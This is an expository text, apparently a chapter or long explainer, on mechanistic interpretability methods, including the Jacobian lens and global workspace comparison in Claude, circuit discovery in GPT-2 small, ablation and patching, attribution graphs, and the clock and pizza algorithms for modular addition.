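Researchers can also use a cognitive theory to decide which representations to look for. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to these processes. People can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed a version of the theory based on neurons with long-range connections.

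Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025. They started with the idea that the contents of a workspace should be reportable. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations at one position in a text affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

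$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The researchers multiply an activation vector by the matrix $J_\ell$, then apply the model's usual method for scoring possible next words. This gives a list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of derivatives. The averaging is meant to capture a general tendency to produce a word and exclude effects specific to one text. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" consists of the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

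When Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the model's activations along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

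The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept, such as "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "6", by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number, and that the "ant" direction doesn't simply contain some of the answer.

The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer, but for a much larger share of the influence on this kind of reasoning. The researchers built a separate probe for each intermediate concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. Someone who studied only the directions with the most variance would probably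 have overlooked the J-space.

Some tasks need the J-space and others don't, which is evidence for a workspace. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A probe would have found the language in every case, but only a test of use, such as this swap, could show that this representation had no effect on continuing the text.

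The model also tracks the length of a line of text to break the next line in the right place. The lens showed no numbers during this routine task. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

By Harding's criteria, this is strong evidence of information and use, at least for the examples where the swaps worked. The swaps do not fully meet her condition of sparing everything else, because although they leave everything at right angles to the two chosen directions unchanged, other properties may overlap with those directions. In a test that applied the same swap to many questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, only 76 of 192 trials succeeded, or 101 when the researchers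 doubled the strength. The swaps worked especially badly for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representations of them don't line up with the words.

The comparison with the brain is looser. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark and agree that the J-space shares several functions with the human workspace. They are well placed to judge the comparison but hardly neutral, since the study supports their theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the company invited their comments, and the researchers added some analyses in response to their questions.

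One of these concerned ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an artificial mixture of the vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity but doubt that the limits match those of humans. People can hold three or four items in working memory. The J-space can hold about 25 word directions at once, but many are facets of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six remained visible.

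A transformer also differs from the brain's workspace, which keeps information active through loops. It passes information through its layers once, and can continue for longer only by writing a word and reading it back. The researchers found no clearly separate specialised processors like those in the theory, and they found that the J-space shares its units with everything else.

Some of the resemblance follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words and so will find representations the model can report. The method also averages over many texts, which favours directions with widespread effects and may explain part of the apparent broadcasting. The effect on silent reasoning is more impressive because the method did not guarantee it. But Gurnee and colleagues consider a simpler explanation for that too. A language model can act only by producing words, so storing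 intermediate results in a format already close to words may be efficient.

The study doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences and takes no position on the question. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, but they urge caution because Claude lacks a body and lasting memories of events. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not demonstrate experience or its absence.

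The lens also gives only an unordered list of words. It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. The researchers have not yet identified the mechanism that brings a line's length into the J-space when someone asks about it but not when the model is only deciding where to break the line.

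## How do researchers find out which operations a network performs?

A researcher may know that a model represents "spider" in its middle layers and then answers "8", without knowing which parts of the model use that representation to produce the answer. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a part of a network claimed to carry out one operation or behaviour. In Olah's articles, a circuit consisted of features joined by weights, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the word the same way. People who study language models have more often treated whole attention heads as the components of a circuit, because there are far fewer of them than features. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has only 144 attention heads.

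### A circuit that completes a surname

Davies and Khakzar give the example of a language model that should complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The model receives "Dursley" as two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". It might have learned the name from the Harry Potter books, but models can also complete names that were not in their training data. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described a circuit that completes such names using two attention heads.

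A head decides where to look by comparing vectors. It computes a query $q_i$ from the vector of the current token $i$, and a key $k_j$ from the vector of each token $j$ up to and including that one. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of its attention that goes to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The head then copies information from each token in proportion to this share.

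The first head in the circuit is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and adds information about that token to the current vector. The vector at "ley" therefore records that "Durs" came before it.

The second is an induction head, which has to be in a later layer because it uses the previous-token head's output. At the final "Durs", its query matches the key at "ley" because that key carries the information "Durs came before". The head therefore attends to "ley" and copies it towards the output, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

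Researchers test for induction heads with a random sequence of tokens that repeats. Only the repetition helps predict the next token, so prior knowledge of names is useless. An induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. Sawant and Krejčí report that these heads appear suddenly during training, just as the model's error drops sharply.

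### Choosing a behaviour and a contrast

Elhage's group worked with very small models that they had trained for the purpose. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small. They believed this was the largest attempt so far to trace a natural behaviour through a language model from input to output. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but the study shows the whole procedure.

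They began by choosing a behaviour that is easy to score. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Their score was the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the other name's. It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses sparse features to study the same task, reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent, presumably because it counts any word except the right name as a mistake.

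Wang and colleagues then made a contrast set by replacing the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence favors one answer. Differences between the model's activations on the original and altered sentences may then show how it identifies the right name.

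The Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders reasoned in a similar way in the 1860s. He gave people a mild electric shock on one foot and had them respond with the hand on the same side. They took about a fifteenth of a second longer when they didn't know in advance which foot would be shocked. Donders took this difference to be the time needed to tell left from right and choose a hand.

Donders's subtraction method assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding a stage to a task leaves the other stages unchanged. By the 1890s, critics were pointing out that this may be false. Someone who knows which foot will be stimulated can get the correct hand ready, so the two tasks also differ in preparation. Sternberg's memory experiment partly avoided the problem by making one stage longer instead of adding a new one.

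Contrast sets have the same weakness. A sentence with three different names may trigger a process that a sentence with two does not, such as keeping track of an extra person. The difference between the two runs then reflects what the contrast sentence added as well as what it removed. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several contrasts, for example one that changes only a name and another that changes only its position.

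### Ablation and the logic of lesions

After choosing a contrast, researchers decide which components to consider and switch some of them off. Wang and colleagues considered only attention heads. They found that the model could still perform the task when they removed any one MLP layer except the first, but not when they removed all the later ones together. Their circuit therefore leaves out something necessary for the task.

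The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero, but this can remove more than intended. Suppose a head always sends the next layer a number between 9 and 11, and only the variation around 10 depends on the names. Setting the number to 0 removes that variation, but also the constant 10, which later layers may rely on. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over contrast sentences with the same structure. This removes the information about names while keeping most of the rest.

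Neurologists have drawn similar inferences from brain damage since the nineteenth century. They usually assume that a damaged brain works like a normal one with a part missing. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* defends this assumption with the case of JB, a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory for speech. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may not hold for other abilities.

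A patient who fails one task but passes another may simply have failed the harder one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to another part impairs Y but not X. The patient H. M. could repeat a short list of digits but could form almost no new lasting memories of events. Another patient, K. F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of memory therefore can't explain both patients' deficits. *From Action to Cognition* argues that lesion studies have contributed most by separating functions in this way, and that locating each function matters less.

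Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two functions have separate mechanisms. David Plaut (1995) damaged a neural network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones, though the network used both places for both kinds of word.

Damaged systems can also compensate. Brains reorganise over weeks or months, but a network can compensate within a single forward pass, without any learning. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copied the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called backup heads, took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a language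 model trained without dropout. If ablating a component has little effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the component does little in the intact network.

A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. The psychologist Richard Gregory remarked in 1961 that removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but that this does not make the resistor a howl suppressor. Similarly, GPT-2 small relies on its first MLP layer when choosing between the names Mary and John, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the layer's function is to choose between them.

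In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many studies of networks for stopping once they have located a part that matters. They cite research on where GPT models store facts. Experiments had pointed to the middle MLP layers, but researchers could not reliably use this result to choose where to edit a fact. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues count Wang and colleagues among those who also explained what each part does.

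### Patching and tracing paths

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. After "Thus, the argument must be val", a model would normally write "id". Davies and Khakzar suggest replacing the induction circuit's output here with its output on the text about the Dursleys. If the circuit works as described, the model should write "ley" instead. Interchange interventions turn this kind of experiment into a formal test of a whole algorithm.

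Electrical stimulation of the brain, as in the experiment on monkeys judging moving dots, is the older counterpart of patching. Stimulation can spread along connections and produce patterns of activity that never occur naturally, so it may show what a region can cause without showing what the region normally does. Patching is less prone to this problem because it inserts an activation that the network itself produced. But the rest of the network is processing a different text, and the combination might never arise otherwise.

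Researchers can patch in two directions. They can put an activation from the contrast sentence into a run that would have succeeded, or restore the original activation in a run that would have failed. When two parts contribute to the same behaviour, the result depends on how they combine:

| How the parts combine | Disrupt one part in a successful run | Restore one part in a failing run |
|---|---|---|
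| The behaviour needs both | It fails | It still fails |
| Either part is enough | It still succeeds | It succeeds |

Researchers who only disrupt parts of a network will miss any part whose function another part can take over. If they only restore parts, they will miss those that have an effect only in combination with others.

Patching a head changes everything that depends on it, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace one component's influence on another. They replaced a head's output with its value on the contrast sentence, but let the change reach only a chosen target and kept the other heads at their original values. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

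Three heads in the last few layers had a strong positive effect on the score. They attended mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that these heads copied whatever name they attended to. To test this, the researchers calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

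The researchers next asked why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching, they found that the name movers' queries depended on four earlier heads. When they disrupted those heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They named the four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

These in turn depended on heads active at the second "John". Some attended directly to the first "John", while others, which were induction heads, attended to the token after it. Both groups mainly passed on the position of the first "John" so that the name movers could avoid it. The induction heads therefore served a different purpose here than completing a surname.

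From these results, Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their full circuit had 26 heads in seven classes, including the backup heads and some that moved the score away from the correct answer.

### How good is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average score. To run $C$, researchers ablate every head outside it.

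The first is faithfulness, which requires the circuit's performance, $F(C)$, to be close to the model's, $F(M)$. The difference was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

The second is completeness. A model might contain two separate circuits for the same task, either of which is enough. A researcher who found only one of them would have a faithful circuit but an incomplete explanation. To detect this, one ablates a set of heads $K$ in both the circuit and the model. For every choice of $K$, the difference

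$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. It was small when the researchers chose heads at random or removed a whole class. But when they searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. The circuit fails this test.

The third is minimality, which excludes unnecessary parts. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ in addition to $K$ clearly changes the score. Every head passed, but some changed the score by only about 1 per cent.

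A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that worked against the answer was off by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete, so researchers judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation. Joseph Miller and colleagues (2024) also found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which ablating a random circuit had much the same effect as ablating a carefully chosen one.

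Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict a new failure. If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to answer "John". Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, see predicting behaviour in new situations as one of the main reasons to study mechanisms. However, this prediction provides only modest support for the circuit. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of it without knowing the circuit, and that some heads responded to the new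 passages in ways they had not analysed.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and they treated three video games it ran, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". A satisfactory explanation would have described how the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using registers to hold numbers and a separate unit to do arithmetic.

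The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some transistors were necessary for just one game, so a researcher could claim to have found Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, and even a double dissociation between them.

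Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Groups of transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. The games differ because their instructions differ, and those instructions are stored outside the processor. A transistor that matters for only one game probably helps carry out an operation that only that game used during startup.

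Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, though they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but it did not reveal how the chip processes instructions.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), accept the result but attribute it to the lack of a hypothesis about behaviour. Nobody was playing the games, and the data covered only ten seconds of activity. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game responds to the joystick and keeps score, then ask what the chip has to do to produce this. People who study circuits in networks get similar advice from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024). This is good advice,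 but on this chip it might reveal the structure of the games sooner than that of the processor, because the processor can run any program.

Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that Jonas and Kording did not try stimulation. It also points out that damage to neurons often changes behaviour slightly, whereas a computer tends either to run or to crash. Neural networks are more like brains in this respect, since ablating one attention head usually shifts the output probabilities a little.

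Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of making one lesion at a time. They used a small network that played Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing one particular neuron had almost no effect, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. One likely reason is that cutting the connection made the neuron send the wrong signal, which would disrupt the network more than no signal. A related phenomenon in neuroscience is the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted.

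Fakhar and Hilgetag instead lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when the parts are added to an empty network one by one, taken over all possible orders. If either of two parts can earn the full 100 points alone, removing just one changes nothing, so single lesions make both look unimportant. But each part adds 100 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most important one.

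This method deals with compensation much better than single lesions do, but researchers have to sample the possible combinations of parts, since even 26 attention heads have about 67 million. It still measures only how much each part contributes, so knowing the Shapley value of every transistor in the 6502 would not be enough to identify the ones that add numbers.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Circuit researchers try to create similar conditions by choosing a narrow task and a closely matched comparison. The microprocessor study is therefore stronger evidence against ablating heads and measuring performance on general text than against Wang and colleagues' procedure.

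### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model responds to a single prompt. Because the graphs are built from features, the method can cover the MLP layers that Wang and colleagues left out.

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a large set of sparse features, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

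They then run the original model on a prompt, record where each attention head looked, and keep these attention patterns fixed. They also add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With these held constant, the influence of each feature on the next is a simple product. If the source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from it to the target feature $t$, its contribution is

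$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A program calculates these contributions, removes the weak ones and draws the rest as a graph. The researchers then label the features, group similar ones, and test their explanation by changing features in the original model.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and these combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" a more likely output. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model output "Sacramento". They drew similar graphs for many other tasks, including addition.

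The fixed attention patterns are a serious limitation. In the Dursley example, a graph could show information about "ley" travelling from the earlier position to the output, but not why the induction head attended to that position, which is the central part of the circuit. The substitute is also imperfect. Without the corrections, the best one had the same most likely next token as the original model only about half the time. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

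Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic began to address attention later in 2025. The score that determines where a head attends is a product of a query and a key, which both depend on sums of features. Researchers can therefore split this score into contributions from pairs of features, such as "Durs" at the current position and "Durs came before" at an earlier one.

Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2026) questioned whether researchers need a transcoder. They traced circuits through a model's ordinary MLP neurons and found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control its choice between singular and plural verbs. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps in questions like the one about Dallas. If this holds more widely, researchers could skip training transcoders and avoid the errors they introduce.

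### Must researchers know the algorithm in advance?

Davies and Khakzar complained in 2024 that, as far as they knew, researchers had needed a full description of the algorithm before they could find any circuit in a real language model. Researchers who look only for algorithms they have already thought of will miss the others, just as BUGGY could diagnose only the subtraction bugs in its catalogue.

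This criticism of Wang and colleagues is too strong. They chose their task partly because people can easily state an algorithm for it, and a programmer might have written the same three steps. But they did not expect the backup heads, and they found induction heads performing an unfamiliar function. The choice of task is more of a problem, because researchers who study only behaviours with an obvious solution will learn little about how networks do anything else.

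A hypothesis formed in advance can also help researchers understand a circuit. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of Lloyd Jeffress, who proposed in 1948 that animals locate a sound by comparing its arrival times at the two ears. In his model, nerve fibres delay the signals by different amounts, and certain cells respond when two signals arrive together. Biologists later confirmed much of this in barn owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the biologists would have understood the circuit without the model. Gerbils solve the same problem differently, so researchers still had to test the hypothesis in each species.

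Automatic methods have since removed much of the need to specify an algorithm. Arthur Conmy and colleagues (2023) wrote a program called ACDC that works backwards from a network's output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the signal on the connection with the signal from a contrast input, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. When ACDC was applied to GPT-2 small on a date-completion task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

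Researchers using ACDC must supply a task, a contrast set and a threshold, but they don't have to propose an algorithm. The method has the same problem as single lesions. If either of two connections is enough for the task, ACDC can remove the first because the second still works, then keep the second because the first is gone. The resulting circuit is faithful to the network's behavior but incomplete. It also shows only connections, so researchers still have to work out what operation each part performs.

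Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) automated the choice of behaviour as well. Their program grouped passages of text for which a model seemed to be using similar internal processes, then traced a circuit for each of thousands of groups. Attribution graphs require only a prompt. Researchers who used one to study a Claude model writing a rhyming couplet had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of the second line, but features for "rabbit" were already active before that line began. Suppressing those features led the model to end the line with "habit" instead.

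These results answer the complaint as it was first stated, since researchers can now find a circuit without knowing the algorithm. But the search still depends on assumptions. Vilas and colleagues point out that even people who claim to start without a theory must decide which components to examine, what to change and which responses to measure. The labels on an attribution graph are also interpretations, made by people or by another language model.

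Researchers have recently begun to give the whole investigation to AI agents, which propose hypotheses and run the experiments. An agent tested on a famous circuit may remember the answer instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the Mary and John circuit written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 named the main classes of head and listed individual heads by number, but it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where Wang and most of the others worked. It also wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's score at the end of the sentence. In the published circuit, they do this only indirectly, by turning the name movers' attention away from "John".

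## When do two systems run the same algorithm?

Marr's binary and decimal calculators show the same digits for the same key presses. Pylyshyn called this weak equivalence, because only the function is the same. He wanted a theory of how people think to meet the standard of strong equivalence, which also requires the same steps.

What counts as one step depends on what a system can do without breaking the task down further. Pylyshyn called a system's fixed set of basic operations, together with the way its memory works, its functional architecture. Suppose Ann and Ben both add 37 and 25 in columns, writing the same marks in the same order. If adding two digits is a basic operation for both of them, they run the same algorithm. If it is basic for Ann, who remembers that 7 and 5 make 12, but Ben has to count up from 7, they run different algorithms.

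Pylyshyn thought psychologists could not draw this line wherever they liked, because he took the functional architecture to be a fact about the mind. He looked for evidence of it in response times and task difficulty. Two systems that run the same algorithm on the same architecture should find the same inputs hard. Ben will take longer to add 7 + 5 than 7 + 1, but Ann should not. The converse doesn't hold, since Townsend's parallel process has the same response times as a serial one.

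Response times don't help with a transformer, because it does the same amount of computation for every sum of a given length. But it gives some correct answers much higher scores than others, and researchers have used these differences much as they use response times.

### The clock algorithm

Modular addition wraps around to 0 at a fixed number $p$. With $p = 12$, it is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do modular addition with a larger $p$ and worked out how it computed the answers. They trained it on only 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, but it eventually got the rest right too.

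Nanda's group found that training had arranged the network's vectors for the numbers in circles. On one such circle, the number $a$ sits at

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where the frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. An ordinary clock has $k = 1$, so each hour is 30 degrees.

On their account, now known as the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. It holds coordinates instead of angles, but school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

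$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Every term multiplies something about $a$ by something about $b$. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how closely its position matches the result:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c = a + b$. For 8 + 6, the angles 240° and 180° add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

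### The pizza algorithm

A very similar network can get the same answers without multiplying, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, halfway between 240° and 180°, and its distance from the centre is cos 30° ≈ 0.87.

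This direction still has to be converted into the answer. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, but its midpoint is at 30°, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through 30° and 210°. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, hence the name. Doubling the angle brings the slices together, because twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is 60° again.

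The network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The same formula with $t$ shifted by 45° gives an approximation to $\sin 2t$. With $t = 210°$, the two results are 0.37 and 0.71, a point at about 63° that is still closest to 2 o'clock. A pair of ordinary units can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The score for each answer is then roughly

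$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. For opposite numbers, the factor is zero:

| | 8 + 6 | 8 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on the circle | 240° and 180° | 240° and 60° |
| Clock: sum of the angles | 60°, so 2 | 300°, so 10 |
| Pizza: midpoint | 210°, length 0.87 | The centre, length 0 |
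| Pizza: direction after doubling | 60°, so 2 | None |

The pairs 8 + 2, 9 + 3 and 7 + 1 all have their midpoint at the centre, though their answers differ. Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, and since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Nearly opposite pairs still produce scores so small that slight errors can outweigh them. The network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers far apart on one are closer together on another. A pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

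They also found that each main circle had a partner circle with a different spacing. The partner works best for the pairs the main circle handles worst. On a twelve-hour clock, the partner would space the hours 60° apart, so 8 and 2 would both land at 120°. Their midpoint is also at 120°, at full length. The opposite direction, 300°, is the position of 10 on the original clock, which is the right answer.

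### Telling them apart

Researchers can use the factor in the pizza's score much as they would use a response time. In a pizza network, but not in a clock network, the score for the right answer should depend on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that distance matters. The value was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network. When they cut each network down to one circle, the pizza network failed on every pair with certain differences, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

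Their other test used gradients. A network that averages two vectors responds the same way to a small change in either one, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The effects of changing each vector had an average similarity of 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

The two networks differed in their attention. The clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply because each head scales the information it copies by attention weights that also depend on the input. In the pizza network, the researchers fixed these weights, so the attention layer could only add the two vectors. They then trained many networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As they increased the proportion of ordinary attention, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher proportion. Some networks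 seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

This fits Pylyshyn's scheme well. The networks compute the same function by different steps, and the basic operations available to them help determine which steps they learn. Anderson's mimicry argument does not apply to this pair, because no invertible function maps one network's internal states to the other's. For example, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 have the same angle sum but different midpoints.

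By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, however, only about a third of their one-layer transformers and a tenth of their deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, if $n$ is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then a number's remainders after division by each factor determine the number up to multiples of $n$.

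Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock by working with remainders. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, which add up to 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

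A unit in a network can respond to a coset if its response is a wave with the right period. When $n = 66$ and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the unit responds equally to 0, 6 and 12. When $n = 67$, which is prime, the same frequency gives a wave that almost repeats every 6 numbers. Each step of 6 shifts the angle by about 5°, so the unit responds strongly to 0, slightly less to 6 and less again to 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like this an approximate coset. Units with different frequencies favour different sets of possible answers, and the right answer gets the highest total across the units.

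They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. In their model, each frequency contributes a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, and the frequencies are random. The right answer then beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies suffice when $n = 59$ and seven when $n = 590$. The exact theorem also needs few remainders, because a number can't have many factors.

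The experiments covered transformers with both kinds of attention and plain networks without attention, all with up to four layers. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew with the logarithm of $n$, as the theorem predicts. In the first layer, nearly every unit's input was close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$. Replacing the units with idealised waves, including in deeper layers, usually didn't make the networks less accurate. When $n$ was 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

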